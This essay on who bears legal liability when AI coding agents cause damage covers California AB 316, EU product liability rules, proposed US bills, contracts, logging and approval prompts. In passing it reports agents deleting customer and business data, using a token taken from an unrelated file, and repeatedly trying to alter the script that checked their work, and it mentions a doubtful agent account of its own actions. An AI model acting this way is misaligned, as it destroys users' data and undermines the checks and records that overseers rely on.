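A California law known as AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts connects it to a point IBM made in 1979, that a computer can't be held accountable, so the people who build or deploy one must be.

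The law covers coding agents because it applies to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which surely include a storage volume. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists software development among the jobs people had already tried giving to agents. All four parties in the table developed or used the agent, so none of them could blame it.

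Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this defence after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that there were no examples of the defence succeeding, so the law probably changes few outcomes.

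It also doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The potter would still have to prove that the shop was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that the bill might keep such evidence out.

The shop can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would take a token from an unrelated file. In practice these are nearly the same argument. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes colleagues who expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, yet the version that became law lets defendants present evidence on foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments. Each widely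 reported accident should make the unforeseeability argument harder to win.

### Faulty software in the EU

The EU instead treats software as a product whose maker must pay for the damage its defects cause. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this rule to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

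Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, reads the directive as covering AI systems and software used over the internet, so it should cover commercial coding agents. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), agents already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Since toolmakers update their agents frequently, lawyers will probably argue over which updates are big enough to trigger the new rules.

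Under the new directive, only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they didn't use it for professional purposes. The customer with the wedding photos could therefore claim, but the potter couldn't. Lemkin and PocketOS lost mostly business data, which the directive wouldn't have covered even if it had already applied. A business in that position has to rely on its contracts or on ordinary national law.

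The customer could claim against the agent's maker, and also against the model's developer if the model was a component that made the agent defective. If those companies are outside the EU, their importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too. The shop doesn't count as a manufacturer if it uses the agent as sold, but it might if it builds its own, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

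Several of the rules favour the customer. Another party's mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the injured person, so the maker owes her no less because the shop left a powerful token in a file. Her own mistake can reduce it, so the maker might argue that she should have kept copies. If the case is too technical for her to prove fully, but she shows that a defect is likely, a court must presume there was one, and the maker can then try to disprove it.

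It is harder to say whether an agent that makes one bad decision among thousands is defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider its instructions and foreseeable uses. OpenAI warns that its automatic approver can make mistakes, and a maker would cite a warning like that in its defense. But courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and preventing damage is the whole purpose of an automatic approver. If courts treat an approver as a product of that kind, or as part of one, its failures could become evidence against the company that sells it.

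A maker can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That would be hard to prove of a fault the maker had already described in its own publications.

Another EU law, the AI Act, deals with supervision more directly. Article 14 requires companies to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't cover an agent that tidies a web shop's storage, although an agent might well write the code for a high-risk system. It also doesn't determine who pays when oversight fails.

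### A proposal to make developers pay

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a proposed US federal law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could let the potter in the mug shop case claim from the model's developer for the lost sales records, which the EU directive doesn't allow.

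Much would depend on who counts as a third party. PocketOS was using the agent, so it might not qualify, but the car-rental firms whose bookings vanished might. The person Andrew's agent removed from the gym's waiting list might qualify too. It's also unclear what would make an action "unintended" when the user's request was vague enough to permit it.

By early December 2026 the Act was still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before finalizing the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the outline on 19 November and named two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. The sponsors describe the bill as a minimum that states could exceed, so California could keep AB 316. Hashim and colleagues call its liability rules ambitious but warn that most of the bill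 wouldn't take effect until 18 months after passage.

That would be unusually quick. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight, partly because President Trump objects to anything that might hold the industry back.

An earlier draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would have divided the liability differently. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers would face claims for financial harm as well as property damage. A company that used AI would count as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Under that rule, the shop wouldn't count as a developer for handling a token carelessly.

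### What contracts and company rules can do

Contracts often decide who ends up paying. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues in a model bill for US states that the biggest developers routinely use contracts with other businesses to disclaim liability and pass it on. A shop that signs such a contract may be agreeing to pay for the agent's mistakes.

The EU directive prevents a company from using a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. But it doesn't stop a toolmaker from compensating the customer with the wedding photos and then recovering the money from the shop under a clause the shop agreed to. If the payment were €2,000, the customer would receive the full amount, and the shop could have to repay all of it to the toolmaker. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void any contract that forces others to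 cover a frontier developer's liability. Blackburn's draft would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, and the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's proposed *AI LEAD Act* has a title on unconscionable limits.

A company can't rewrite a large toolmaker's terms, but it can make rules for its own staff. It could, for example, require a senior engineer to sign off every change an agent writes. But if agents submit more changes than the engineer can read, the engineer will soon be signing off work without reading it properly. The rule makes more sense if it covers only changes that could affect live data, customers or security, and if the engineer can send work back without having to justify the delay.

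Naming an owner for each agent can also help, by giving someone a reason to check its work. Code reviews go out under the Nuro engineer's name, so he has a clear reason to check every one, and he does. At GitLab, by contrast, nobody was responsible for counting the rate limits, and the plan left some out. An owner also needs the power to act. Otherwise, naming one only decides in advance who gets blamed, as would happen if the mug shop's developer owned the agent but couldn't remove the token or order a backup.

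After an accident, the people involved need a record of what happened. A useful log would include the request as the user typed it, the permission settings, every command with its result, which token the agent used and what the approver decided. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, since Heumann's agents repeatedly tried to change the script that checked their work. The agent's own account afterwards can't replace the log, as the doubtful "confession" at PocketOS showed.

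Logs can also be evidence in court. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a toolmaker's product was defective if the toolmaker fails to hand over relevant evidence the court requires. An injured person has three years to start a claim from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company that erases its logs after 30 days could easily have none left to produce when a claim begins.

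### Should the person who clicked "approve" take the blame?

People who want to keep responsibility with the user point out that the user chose to delegate the work and benefits from it. Users also know things that a toolmaker can't, such as which of two similarly named volumes holds the wedding photos. And users would have less reason to read a request if they bore no responsibility for approving it. The Senate committee argues more generally that people who are immune from liability have less reason to plan and act carefully.

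The opposing argument is that blame works only if the person could have done better. In Anthropic's experiment, most people approved the dangerous command. The threat of punishment might make them more attentive for a while, but they still wouldn't know what a script called "cleanup" was about to delete. The toolmaker decides what the prompt shows, and Hossain and colleagues found that people approve fewer unsafe actions when it shows more. If the user takes all the blame for a bad approval, the toolmaker has less reason to improve the prompt.

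The Future of Life Institute goes further and argues that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm, because only they have access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. This argument is convincing for the model's tendency to borrow tokens, which no customer can train out of it. It is much less convincing for the token itself or the missing backup, because the developer of a model that thousands of companies use can't inspect each company's storage.

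Blame for an action somebody approved should depend less on whether they clicked "yes" than on whether they could have understood the action from what they saw, had time to think about it, and were free to refuse. A developer who approves "Delete all customer photos and their backups; this cannot be undone" should take much of the blame. A developer who approves the sixtieth request of the afternoon, to run a cleanup script, deserves far less, and more should fall on the company that designed the prompt and the employer that expected someone to review 60 of them.

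No person approved the deletion at the mug shop, because the automatic approver allowed it while everyone was asleep. It is fair to hold the developer responsible for the vague request. But somebody at the shop had decided that agents could run overnight on a machine with access to customers' data, and that decision deserves at least as much scrutiny as the developer's request.
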